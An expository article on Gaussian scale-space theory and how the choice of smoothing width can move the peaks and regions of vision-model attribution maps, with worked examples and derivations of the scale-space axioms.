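# Scale-space theory and feature-attribution maps: does a vision model's evidence stay in the same place when the smoothing changes?

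## What an attribution map claims and how smoothing can change it

A feature-attribution map is an array of numbers laid over an image, each scoring how much one pixel or small region contributed to a vision model's output, such as a classifier's score for the label "kitchen". People usually view the array as a heat map, also called a saliency map, and take the bright places to be the parts of the image that the model relied on. Scale-space theory is an older branch of computer vision that studies how the structures in an image change as smoothing increases. An attribution map is itself an image, and nearly every one has been smoothed in some way before the reader sees it, so it makes sense to ask whether the bright places would stay where they are if the amount of smoothing changed.

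Whether a model's evidence stays in the same place when the smoothing changes matters in fields such as medical imaging. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, writes that saliency maps routinely accompany mammography classifiers, and that when a map highlights the lesion, readers take this as evidence that the malignancy score is based on the cancer.

### One map at two widths

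Suppose a classifier labels a 224 × 224 pixel photograph "kitchen". A kettle stands on the left and a stove on the right, with their centres 100 pixels apart. The attribution map has a small, sharp spot on the kettle and a broad, fainter patch on the stove. Let both be bell-shaped (Gaussian). The kettle's spot has height 1 and a standard deviation of 2 pixels, and the stove's patch has height 0.4 and a standard deviation of 10 pixels.

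Now smooth the map by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, the kernel width. A bump of height $A$ and standard deviation $s$ comes out with height

$$A\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

At σ = 1 pixel, the kettle's spot has height 0.80 and the stove's patch 0.40, so the strongest point of the map lies on the kettle. At σ = 4.5 pixels, the heights are 0.17 and 0.33, so the strongest point lies on the stove. It moves from the kettle to the stove at about σ = 2.6 pixels.

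Narrow and wide smoothing can put the peak of the same attribution map in different places, even though the model and the photograph are unchanged. The peak under narrow smoothing marks the highest average score over a patch two or three pixels across, and the peak under wide smoothing marks the highest average over a patch about ten pixels across. Both describe the map correctly, but each description is incomplete without the smoothing width. Whether either peak locates evidence the model used for the label depends on what the scores measured before smoothing.

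### Four ways to compute the scores

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give a general definition of an attribution map in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A network takes an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_N)$ and returns a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. For a chosen class, an attribution method returns a number $R_i for each component $x_i$, and these numbers, arranged in the shape of the input, form the map. In a colour photograph, $x_i$ is the intensity of one colour channel at one pixel.

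The plain gradient is the simplest choice:

$$R_i=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The derivative of the class score with respect to $x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) motivated its use by approximating the network near the given image with a linear function whose weights are these derivatives. If a pixel's derivative is large in magnitude, a small change to that pixel changes the score a lot. They took the absolute values and kept the largest across the three colour channels, which gives one number per pixel.

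Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the intensity itself:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, read the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting $x_i$ to zero. Ancona and colleagues illustrate how this differs from the gradient alone with a model that predicts capital from two investments, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, whatever the amounts invested. With 1,000 in $x_1$ and 10 in $x_2$, the products are 1,050 and 100, which reverses the ranking. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out a drawback of multiplying by the input on images. If black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly identifies the ball.

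Both formulas look at the network only at the image itself, and there the score may have gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. They pick a baseline image $x'$, often all black, and average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

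Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). Sundararajan and colleagues show the advantage of integrating along this path with a small network that has a single input and computes $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give $x$ no credit. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in output, $f(2)-f(0)$. In general the scores $R_i$ add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, a property they call completeness.

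Grad-CAM works inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of feature maps, small grids that record where in the image the network detected some pattern. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at grid cell $(i,j)$, usually in the last convolutional layer, and $Z$ for the number of cells. As Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define it, the method first averages the gradient over each feature map to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted feature maps:

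$$w_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad R_{ij}=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

Taking the maximum with zero keeps only the positive evidence for the class. The resulting map has the same grid size as the layer, 14 × 14 in the VGG network they used, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Interpolation then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents Grad-CAM as the alternative to gradient maps that are noisy from pixel to pixel.

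These four formulas measure different things, and there is no neutral fifth one to check them against. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, which they sort under five headings: what counts as an absent feature, the reference input, the path between reference and input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing credit back through the network. Blurring the finished map falls under none of these headings, but in the kitchen example blurring alone moved the peak from one object to another.

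The formula also affects what a smoothed score can mean. With integrated gradients, the scores in a region sum to the part of the output change that the method credits to that region, so adding up neighbouring pixels makes sense. A sum of absolute gradients can't be interpreted this way, because it adds up sensitivities to separate small changes, with the signs removed.

### Measuring the width of a kernel

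On an image, the Gaussian kernel is

$$g(u,v;t)=\frac{1}{2\pi t}\,e^{-(u^2+v^2)/(2t)},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the kernel's centre. Smoothing a map $M$ means computing, at every position, the sum of all the map's values weighted by a kernel centred there. The notation follows Lindeberg (1994), in *Scale-space theory*, who calls $t$ the scale parameter. It is the variance of the Gaussian, so $\sigma=\sqrt t$, and doubling σ multiplies $t$ by four. Roughly speaking, smoothing suppresses most structure shorter than σ. The collection of all smoothed versions of a signal, ordered by $t$, is its scale-space, and Lindeberg gives conditions under which the Gaussian is the only kernel that can generate it.

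Researchers who make statistical maps of the brain describe the same kernel by its full width at half maximum (FWHM), the distance across the bell at half its height. The bell falls to half where $e^{-r^2/(2\sigma^2)}=\tfrac12$, that is, at distance $r=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2}$ from the centre. Twice this distance gives

$$\text{FWHM}=2\sqrt{2\ln 2}\;\sigma\approx 2.355\,\sigma.$$

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) blurred gradient maps before looking for the strongest point, setting σ to 0.02 times the longer side of the image. On a square image 224 pixels wide, σ is about 4.5 pixels, which converts to a $t$ of about 20 square pixels and an FWHM of about 10.5 pixels. This is the wider of the two kernels in the kitchen example. It helps to check which measure a number refers to, because "1-mm smoothing" means a σ of 1 mm if the number gives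 σ, but only 0.42 mm if it gives the FWHM.

### Peak, region and share

A localisation claim is a statement that the evidence for an output lies at a given place. People make three kinds of localisation claim from attribution maps.

A peak claim uses only the position of the highest score. Zhang and colleagues test such claims with the pointing game. For each object category in a photograph, they find the map's maximum and count a hit if it falls on or within 15 pixels of an object of that category. Accuracy is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses.

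A region claim uses the set of high-scoring pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues keep every pixel above 15% of the map's maximum, take the largest connected piece and draw a box around it. Another version needs no threshold. Given an outline of the object that contains $K$ pixels, it takes the $K$ highest-scoring pixels of the map and measures what fraction lies inside the outline. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced this score as relevance rank accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) relies on it.

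A claim about the share of the total is based on the sum of the scores inside a region divided by the sum over the whole image. Arras and colleagues call this ratio relevance mass accuracy. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) uses the same ratio on a grid of $n\times n$ photographs, but counts only positive scores. If the scores are spread evenly, each photograph has a share of $1/n^2$, so that is the baseline. Jaheen computes both a peak score and a share-based score for the same mammograms, and compares each with the score expected by chance for a lesion of that size.

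Smoothing affects these claims differently. The calculations below are for the kitchen map, with the kettle's outline taken as a disc of radius 6 pixels (113 pixels in all) around the sharp spot.

| Claim | σ = 1 pixel | σ = 4.5 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | kettle | stove |
| Largest region above 15% of the maximum | stove, radius 16 pixels | stove, radius 21 pixels |
| Part of the 113 top-scoring pixels that lies on the kettle | 23% | 0% |
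| Share of the total in the left half of the photograph | 9% | 9% |

The peak moves to a different object, but the left half's share of the total stays the same. Smoothing spreads score only over short distances, so very little of the kettle's score crosses the middle of the photograph. At the narrow width, the claims contradict one another, since the peak is on the kettle and the largest region is on the stove.

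Smoothing can also change a region's share of the attribution while leaving the peak in place. Suppose a map has a single bump, of standard deviation 3 pixels, at the centre of a round lesion of radius 6 pixels. Before smoothing, 86% of the total lies inside the lesion. After smoothing with σ = 4.5 pixels, only 46% does, because the bump has spread over the lesion's edge. The peak has not moved, and the top-scoring pixels, if we take as many as the lesion contains, still fill it exactly. But the region above 15% of the maximum has grown from a radius of 5.8 pixels to 10.5, so a box drawn around it would now be much too large. Smoothing has little effect on a region's share when the region is large compared with the kernel, and the peak stays in place when there is no broader bump to overtake it.

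Gradients can be negative, but the rank and mass scores need maps without negative values, so anyone using these scores has to choose how to remove the signs and merge the colour channels. Arras and colleagues found no agreed way to do this and tried ten. The result also depends on whether the map is blurred before or after the signs are removed. If neighbouring pixels alternate between +1 and −1, a wide blur followed by absolute values gives almost zero, but taking absolute values first gives 1 everywhere.

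A claim can describe the map correctly and still be wrong about the model. Arras and colleagues note that classifiers sometimes recognise an object by its background, so a peak off the object may accurately show what the network used. For ordinary photographs, we have no independent record of what the network used, so we can't check whether the peak is accurate.

### What a noise model is

A noise model is a stated probability distribution for the differences between repeated measurements. If a stone is weighed sixteen times on the same balance, for example, each reading might be modeled as the true weight plus a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.2 grams. The average of the sixteen readings then has a standard error of 0.2/√16 = 0.05 grams. Under this model, the averages for two equally heavy stones would differ by at least 0.1 grams about one time in six, so a difference of that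 size is weak grounds for calling one stone heavier. We can't judge the difference between the kettle's 0.80 and the stove's 0.40 this way. Computing the gradient again for the same network and photograph gives the same map, so there is no scatter of repeated readings from which to build a distribution. When people speak of "noise" in attribution maps, they mean that the maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that one cannot tell in advance whether the speckle reflects how the network classifies, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats this as uncertain.

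### Where smoothing enters

Smoothing can act on the finished map, as in the kitchen example. Rao and colleagues propose it as a step after attribution, and *FAME* (2026), a method for image classification and face recognition, also blurs its maps with a Gaussian. Here σ is a distance in the image plane, in pixels or millimetres. Grad-CAM's coarse grid has a similar effect, without anyone choosing a σ.

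Smoothing can also act on the gradient, before the map is finished. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradient maps. Its σ is the standard deviation of the noise, in units of pixel intensity. It can't be converted to a σ in pixels, even though both parameters are written as σ and both operations are called "smoothing".

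Smoothing can also be applied to the input photograph. *A benchmark analysis of saliency-based explainable deep learning methods* (2025) describes blur integrated gradients as blurring the input image progressively across the steps of the integration. Sarpong and Commey class it as a path method. Its path runs through the scale-space of the photograph instead of along a straight line from a black image. Its σ is again a distance in the image plane, but here it determines the image the network receives.

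## Gaussian scale-space and what it guarantees

Blurring a finished attribution map and blurring an input photograph are the same operation on different arrays of numbers. Scale-space theory describes what this operation does to any array, whatever its numbers mean. Let $f(x)$ be the array's value at position $x$ in the image plane. (In the attribution formulas above, $x$ stood for the whole input.) The scale-space of $f$ is

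$$L(x;t)=\bigl(g(\cdot\,;t)*f\bigr)(x)=\int g(u;t)\,f(x-u)\,du,\qquad L(x;0)=f(x).$$

The star stands for convolution, the weighted averaging described earlier.

### Smoothing as diffusion

Write $r$ for the distance from the kernel's centre and $\nabla^2$ for the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. Differentiating the two-dimensional Gaussian gives

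$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial t}=\Bigl(\frac{r^2}{2t^2}-\frac1t\Bigr)g,\qquad \nabla^2 g=\Bigl(\frac{r^2}{t^2}-\frac2t\Bigr)g,$$

so the kernel changes with $t$ at half the rate of its Laplacian. $L$ is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the kernel, so the same relation holds for $L$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t}=\tfrac12\nabla^2L.$$

This is the diffusion equation, which also describes how heat spreads through a uniform metal plate. If the map's values are temperatures, $t$ is the time since the heating stopped. The Laplacian is negative where a point is hotter than the average of its surroundings, so such points cool, and points colder than their surroundings warm up.

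The equation also explains why the stove's peak overtook the kettle's in the kitchen example. The top of a bell-shaped bump of height $A$ and standard deviation $s$ initially falls at the rate $A/s^2$. This rate is 0.25 per unit of $t$ for the kettle's spot and 0.004 for the stove's patch, about sixty times slower.

Formulas can differ between papers because the convention for $t$ varies. *Linear scale-space* (Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny, 1994) sets $t=\sigma^2/2$, which removes the ½ from the equation.

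### From Witkin to Lindeberg

The term "scale-space" dates from Witkin's 1983 paper *Scale-Space Filtering*. Witkin wanted to describe a one-dimensional signal by the extrema (maxima and minima) of the signal and its first few derivatives. A derivative has to be taken over some neighbourhood, but he saw "seldom a principled basis for choosing its size". He therefore smoothed the signal with Gaussians over a continuous range of widths and studied how the extrema changed with the width. He observed that new extrema never appeared as the width grew.

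A year later Koenderink extended the idea to images. He treated $t$ as an extra axis and required that any grey level at a coarse scale be traceable to the same grey level at a finer one, a condition he called causality. He derived the diffusion equation from this condition and the equal treatment of all positions, directions and scales. Lindeberg (2013), in *Generalized axiomatic scale-space theory*, credits Koenderink with the first proof in the Western literature that the kernel must be Gaussian. In Japan, Iijima had derived the Gaussian from axioms more than twenty years earlier.

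Starting in 1990, Lindeberg classified all one-dimensional kernels that never add extrema and restated causality in a form that also works on a pixel grid. He also developed a theory directly for digital signals instead of approximating the continuous one.

### The axioms

An axiom here is a requirement on the smoothing method. The visual system in this setting knows nothing about the scene in advance, so the axioms require the smoothing to be neutral. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) still gives the classical list of axioms in much the same form.

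Linearity means that smoothing a weighted sum of two maps gives the same weighted sum of the two smoothed maps. For example, averaging ten maps and then blurring the average gives the same result as blurring all ten and then averaging them. Lindeberg argues that the earliest stage of processing should make as few irreversible decisions as possible, and a linear operation applies the same rule to strong and weak values.

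Shift invariance means that moving the input only moves the output by the same amount, so the method processes an object the same way wherever it appears in the image. Linearity and shift invariance together force the method to be a convolution, with one kernel for each value of $t$. The remaining axioms restrict the kernel's shape.

The semi-group property ties the scales together:

$$g(\cdot\,;t_1)*g(\cdot\,;t_2)=g(\cdot\,;t_1+t_2).$$

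Smoothing with σ = 3 pixels and then with σ = 4 pixels equals smoothing once with σ = 5 pixels, because the variances add (9 + 16 = 25). Going from any scale to a coarser one is therefore also Gaussian smoothing, so whatever holds for smoothing the original also holds between any two scales. Any Gaussian blur a map already has from an earlier stage counts toward its scale, so its total σ is larger than the σ of the latest smoothing.

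Symmetry means that smoothing acts the same way in every direction in the image. Lindeberg shows that without it the other axioms also allow elongated Gaussians, including ones whose centre drifts steadily as $t$ grows. A drifting kernel would shift every peak in the map. Requiring the kernel to be unchanged by reflection through the origin removes the drift, and requiring it to be unchanged by any rotation makes it round.

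The kernel's weights should also be nonnegative and add up to one, so that smoothing takes a weighted average and leaves a uniform map unchanged.

The last axiom is that smoothing must not create new structure. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny show how this can fail by shrinking a brain scan from 240 × 80 pixels to 48 × 16 and enlarging it again by repeating pixels. The result is coarser, but it has regularly spaced sharp edges that were not in the scan.

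For a one-dimensional signal, this axiom means that smoothing must not increase the number of local extrema. Some ordinary averages violate it. In *Scale-Space for Discrete Signals*, Lindeberg takes a signal that is zero except for the consecutive values 2, −3, 2, which has three extrema. Replacing each value by the plain average of itself and its two neighbours gives ⅔, −⅓, ⅓, −⅓, ⅔, which has five. Weights of ¼, ½, ¼ give ½, ¼, −½, ¼, ½, which still has three. Lindeberg proves that a three-point average with positive weights $a$, $b$, $c$, where $b$ is the middle weight, never adds extrema exactly when $b^2\ge4ac$. Equal weights don't meet this condition.

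Counting doesn't work for images, for a reason explained below, so Lindeberg replaced it with a condition on heights, non-enhancement of local extrema:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t}\le0\ \text{ at every local maximum},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial t}\ge0\ \text{ at every local minimum}.$$

A peak may shrink as smoothing increases, but it may not grow, and a hollow may fill up but not deepen.

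### Why the Gaussian is the only kernel left

The argument is easiest to follow on a single row of pixels. Linearity, shift invariance and the semi-group property, plus some continuity in $t$, imply that each value changes at a rate that is a fixed weighted sum of the current values:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t}(x;t)=\sum_k a_k\,L(x-k;t).$$

Suppose $a_5$ were positive. Then we could build a signal with a modest local maximum at $x$ and an enormous value five pixels away, and the enormous value would push the maximum up. If $a_5$ were negative, an enormous negative value would do the same. So every weight beyond the immediate neighbours must be zero. The neighbours' own weights can't be negative, or else lowering a neighbour would raise the maximum. On a perfectly flat signal, each pixel counts as both a maximum and a minimum, so its value can't change at all, and the weights must add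 up to zero. By symmetry, the left and right neighbours have equal weights. What remains is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t}(x;t)=\tfrac12\bigl[L(x-1;t)-2L(x;t)+L(x+1;t)\bigr],$$

where the factor ½ only fixes the unit of $t$. The bracket is the pixel version of a second derivative, so this is the diffusion equation on a grid. *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* (2026) uses nearly the same list of axioms for time series.

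For continuous images, the same requirements allow only second derivatives in space, so the smoothing kernel must be Gaussian. Lindeberg states the theorem for any number of dimensions, under technical smoothness conditions.

Another derivation replaces the condition on extrema with the requirement that all the kernels be stretched copies of one shape, so that the method has no preferred unit of length. A Fourier transform splits a signal into waves of different frequencies ω and turns convolution into multiplication. The semi-group property then forces the kernel's transform to be an exponential. Adding the stretching requirement and rotational symmetry leaves the family $e^{-\alpha|\sigma\omega|^p}$, where α and $p$ are positive constants. The Gaussian is the case $p=2$. Other researchers have developed scale-spaces for values of $p$ below 2, but Lindeberg notes that these do not satisfy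 non-enhancement, so $p$ must be 2 if peaks are never to grow.

The Gaussian is unique only among linear methods. *The circular SiZer, inferred persistence of shape parameters* (2014) points out that some non-linear diffusions also keep extrema from growing. Blurs in practice don't always satisfy the axioms, either. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* finds that the kernels of real cameras are linear and shift-invariant in fixed coordinates, but have the semi-group property only under certain conditions. Lindeberg offers the Gaussian as the neutral choice when little is known beforehand, and writes that it should be possible to design a better filter for a sufficiently specific task. The axioms also don't fix σ, so they can't determine whether the kettle or the stove is the right answer.

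### The kernel for pixels

Attribution maps live on grids, and a Gaussian read off at the pixel centres doesn't quite inherit the properties of the continuous one. Solving the grid version of the diffusion equation for a single bright pixel gives the kernel that does:

$$T(n;t)=e^{-t}I_n(t).$$

Here $n$ is the distance in whole pixels and $I_n$ is the modified Bessel function of order $n$, which numerical libraries supply. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, lists the properties that hold exactly for this kernel: its weights sum to one, its variance is $t$, and it satisfies the semi-group property and non-enhancement. On a row of pixels, it also never adds extrema. To smooth an image, one can apply the kernel along the rows and then the columns.

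The sampled Gaussian is inaccurate when σ is small. At σ = 0.3 pixels, the sampled weights add up to 1.34 and their standard deviation is only about 0.09 pixels, so the kernel inflates the map's values by a third and hardly smooths them. Rescaling the weights corrects the sum but not the standard deviation. Integrating the Gaussian over each pixel is another common fix, but it adds about 1/12 to the variance at larger scales. Lindeberg also proved that in one dimension the sampled Gaussian never adds extrema to the original signal, but that the version smoothed at a larger $t_2$ is guaranteed to have no more extrema than the version at $t_1$ only if $t_2/t_1$ is an odd integer. *Approximation properties relative to continuous scale space for hybrid discretizations* (2024) describes the Bessel kernel as the more principled choice.

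This matters very little for attribution maps at σ = 4.5 pixels, because Lindeberg found the sampled Gaussian very accurate once σ exceeds about one grid spacing. It could matter on Grad-CAM's coarse grid, where σ = 4.5 pixels is only 0.28 of a 16-pixel cell, well within the range where the sampled kernel fails.

### One dimension and two

In one dimension, Gaussian smoothing creates no new extrema. Suppose the signal rises steadily from left to right over some stretch. A new maximum there would need a new dip beside it, so the slope would have to fall from a positive value to zero somewhere. But the slope also obeys the diffusion equation, because differentiating a smoothed signal is the same as smoothing its derivative. The point where the slope is about to reach zero is a local minimum of the slope, and diffusion never lowers a local minimum, so the signal keeps rising there. *Crossings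 of smooth shot noise processes* (2012) treats the claim as a widespread idea that requires conditions, and gives some for functions with two continuous derivatives.

In two or more dimensions, an existing maximum still can't grow, but a new one can appear. The standard example, as Lindeberg retells it, comes from *A Multiresolution Hierarchical Approach to Image Segmentation Based on Intensity Extrema* (Lifshitz and Pizer, 1990). Two broad hills, one higher than the other, have a deep valley between them. A narrow ridge crosses the valley, sloping downhill all the way from the higher top to the lower one. The lower top is not a local maximum, because the ridge rises from it. Smoothing wears down the narrow ridge much faster than the broad hills, so the lower hill eventually has a local maximum of its own.

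In a numerical version of the example, an attribution map has two round hills, each with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The left hill has a height of 1, and the right hill, 40 pixels away, has a height of 0.5. A thin horizontal streak of height 2 is added to them, centred on the taller hill, with a standard deviation of 20 pixels along its length and 1 pixel across. The map then has one maximum, and its values fall steadily along the streak from the taller hill to the lower one and beyond.

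| Distance along the streak from the taller hill | Unsmoothed | σ = 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 3.00 | 1.18 |
| 27 pixels | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| 38 pixels | 0.82 | 0.47 |

At σ = 5 pixels there is a dip 27 pixels along and a new maximum at about 38 pixels. The new maximum first appears at about σ = 1.4 pixels. Its value has fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, but it stands out as a peak because the values between it and the original peak have fallen faster. Someone who counts peaks would therefore report one piece of evidence in the unsmoothed map and two in the smoothed one.

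The one-dimensional argument breaks down here because the streak loses height sideways. A short polynomial isolates the effect:

$$L(x,y;t)=x^3-3xt-6xy^2-6y^2-6t.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and $t$ is measured from the moment the new maximum appears. Differentiation confirms that $L$ solves the diffusion equation. The slope along the crest $y=0$ is $3x^2-3t$. Before $t=0$ the slope is positive everywhere, so the crest keeps rising towards the right. Just after $t=0$ there is a maximum at $x=-\sqrt t$ and a saddle point (a pass between two heights) at $x=+\sqrt t$. This pair appears because the term $-6xy^2$ makes the crest narrower towards the right, so diffusion lowers the uphill side faster. *On the monotonicity of spatial critical points evolving under curvature-driven flows* (2013) cites an explicit solution of this kind by Damon, and *When do cosmic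 peaks, filaments or walls merge?* (2020) derives the local conditions under which such a pair appears in maps of matter in the universe.

Changing the kernel would not help. Lindeberg reports that in two dimensions every kernel can add a local extremum to some images, apart from trivial kernels that hardly count as smoothing. He thinks the fault lies in using the number of extrema to measure image structure, not in the Gaussian, because the ridge is fine structure and should vanish before the hills.

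### The total stays, the positions don't

Since the kernel's weights add up to one, smoothing preserves the sum of all the values in the map, including negative ones. On a finite image, this depends on how the program handles the border, because some of the score is lost if it treats everything beyond the edge as zero. Smoothing also cannot raise the map's highest value or reduce its lowest.

None of these guarantees keeps a peak in place. Non-enhancement limits the height of each peak separately but doesn't preserve their ranking, so the highest point of the map can jump from one object to another, as it did from the kettle to the stove. A peak can also end up where the original map had almost nothing. Suppose a map of a small face has two equal spots, one on each eye, 12 pixels apart and each with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. Once σ reaches about 5.7 pixels, they merge into a single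 peak halfway between them, on the bridge of the nose, where the unsmoothed map has only 2% of the height of either spot. The axioms all still hold, but a peak claim based on the smoothed map would be about a part of the face that the original map barely marks. Tracing the peak on the nose back to the two eyes requires linking structures across scales, which takes additional rules.

### The guarantee covers only what goes into the blur

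The guarantees apply to the function that the Gaussian smooths and to a few quantities computed from the result. For one-dimensional signals, Lindeberg proved that the number of extrema also can't rise in the output of a further operation if that operation is linear and gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the smoothing. Derivatives meet both conditions, and the argument about steepness relied on this.

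Multiplying a smoothed gradient map by the photograph's pixel intensities brings back the photograph's fine texture and may add any number of new peaks, so the guarantees of Gaussian scale-space don't apply to the product.

When a detector's response is non-linear, blurring the picture can even turn a low point in its output into a high one. For example, a detector for mid-grey might respond to brightness $L$ with $4L(1-L)$, which is 0 for black and for white and 1 for the grey halfway between. Suppose the picture is a white dot on a black background, with a Gaussian brightness profile that has a peak of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The response at the dot's centre is 0. Blurring the picture with σ = 3 pixels lowers the brightness at the centre to 0.5. The theory requires this brightness maximum to fall, but the detector's response there rises to 1, its highest possible value.

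An image classifier applies a long series of non-linear operations, so its class score can rise or fall as the photograph becomes blurrier, and the axioms don't limit either change. This weakens the case when researchers cite the axioms in support of an attribution method that blurs its input. SmoothGrad smooths the gradient as a function of the pixel intensities, so the guarantee limits how the gradient at one pixel behaves across slightly different photographs. It does not apply to peaks in the image plane.

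## Following peaks and regions from one scale to the next

To say that a peak moved when the smoothing changed, we need a rule for matching peaks across kernel widths. The scale-space axioms don't include one. Koenderink, who called this subject "deep structure", first suggested following places that keep the same value from scale to scale. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny explain that this works badly for peaks because a peak's value must fall as smoothing increases, so its top value at one scale no longer occurs there at the next. Lifshitz and Pizer built regions in medical images this way and found that a point in one peak's region could leave it as $t$ grew. Later work follows the peak's position instead of its value.

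### Paths of peaks

At the top of a peak, the slope of the smoothed map is zero in every direction. If $t$ increases slightly, the zero-slope point usually moves slightly, and joining up its positions gives an extremum path. For a single row of pixels, its speed is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\frac12\,\frac{L_{xxx}}{L_{xx}},$$

where $L_{xx}$ and $L_{xxx}$ are the second and third derivatives of the smoothed signal at the peak. The third derivative measures how lopsided the peak is. A symmetrical peak stays where it is, and a lopsided one drifts towards its gentler side. The second derivative measures how sharply the top is curved, so flat-topped peaks drift fastest. For images, the matrix of second derivatives takes the place of $L_{xx}$.

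The speed at which a peak moves as $t$ changes has no upper limit. Lindeberg points out in *Behaviour of image structures in scale-space* that for any change in $t$, however small, and any distance, however large, some signal has a peak that moves further than that. A general rule such as "one more pixel of kernel width moves a peak by at most two pixels" is therefore impossible, because how far a peak drifts depends on the map.

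### Two equal spots that merge

Suppose an attribution map has two equal Gaussian spots of height 1, each with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and their centres are 20 pixels apart. Smoothing increases the variance of each spot from 9 to $v=9+t$. Along the line through the centres, the second derivative of a single Gaussian at distance $r$ from its centre is

$$\Bigl(\frac{r^2}{v^2}-\frac1v\Bigr)\times(\text{its value there}),$$

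which changes sign at $r=\sqrt v$. The midpoint lies 10 pixels from both centres. As long as $v$ is below 100, both spots curve upwards there and the midpoint is a dip between two peaks. Above 100, both curve downwards and it is a peak. The two peaks therefore merge at $t=10^2-3^2=91$, a kernel width of about 9.5 pixels.

The merged peak has a height of $2\times\frac{9}{100}\,e^{-1/2}\approx0.11$. Before smoothing, the map's value there was $2e^{-100/18}\approx0.008$, under 1% of its maximum. This is how the two eyes in the earlier example produced a peak on the bridge of the nose.

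Most of the movement happens just before the merger. Each peak's distance $x$ from the midpoint satisfies $x=10\tanh(10x/v)$, so $x\approx\sqrt{3(91-t)}$ close to the merger. The table also shows the case where one spot has a height of 0.9 instead of 1.

| Kernel width σ (pixels) | Equal spots: distance of each peak from the midpoint | Unequal spots: higher peak | Unequal spots: lower peak |
|---|---|---|---|
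| 5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 6.5 | gone |
| 9.5 | 1.5 | 5.2 | gone |
| 12 | 0 (merged) | 1.5 | gone |

The peaks are in almost exactly the same places in the maps at σ = 3 and σ = 5 pixels, but increasing σ to 9.5 pixels changes them noticeably.

The unequal case is more typical, because two spots in a real map are almost never exactly equal. Here the lower peak disappears at σ ≈ 8.7 pixels, when it meets the low point of the ridge between the two spots. The higher peak moves smoothly from the centre of its spot to a place 1.5 pixels from the midpoint, where the unsmoothed map has less than 2% of its maximum. If "the same peak" means only "on the same extremum path", the peak between the spots is the same peak as the one on the higher spot, even though the lower spot now contributes nearly as much to it as the higher one does.

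### Blobs and the four events

A peak is only a point, so it helps to follow a region as well. If we picture the map as a landscape under slowly sinking water, each peak first appears as a small island, which grows until it joins another at a pass, or saddle point. The water level at that moment is the peak's base level. The part of the landscape that belongs to the peak and rises above this level is a grey-level blob. The area it covers on the map is its support region, its height above the base level is its contrast, and its volume combines area and contrast in one number.

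Grey-level blobs exist at a single scale. Lindeberg (1993), in *Detecting Salient Blob-Like Image Structures and Their Scales*, links them across scales along an extremum path to form a scale-space blob. The scale-space blob lasts until its peak or the pass that bounds it takes part in an event. In a typical image, each event creates or removes one peak and one pass together. The effect on the blobs depends on whether the pass bounds one blob or two.

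In a merge, a peak meets a pass that also bounded a neighbouring blob, and the two blobs become one. Both versions of the two-spot example end in a merge. Lindeberg counts the result as a new blob, so the higher spot's blob ends there even though its extremum path continues. This describes what has happened to the evidence better than the path does, and it doesn't depend on whether the heights were exactly equal. Lindeberg notes that this makes the relations between blobs more stable than those between individual peaks and passes.

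An annihilation also removes a peak together with a pass, but the pass bounded only the blob that disappears. This can happen if that blob's neighbour has two tops. The higher pass between the two tops sets the extent of both, so the lower pass, which leads to the disappearing blob, bounds only that blob.

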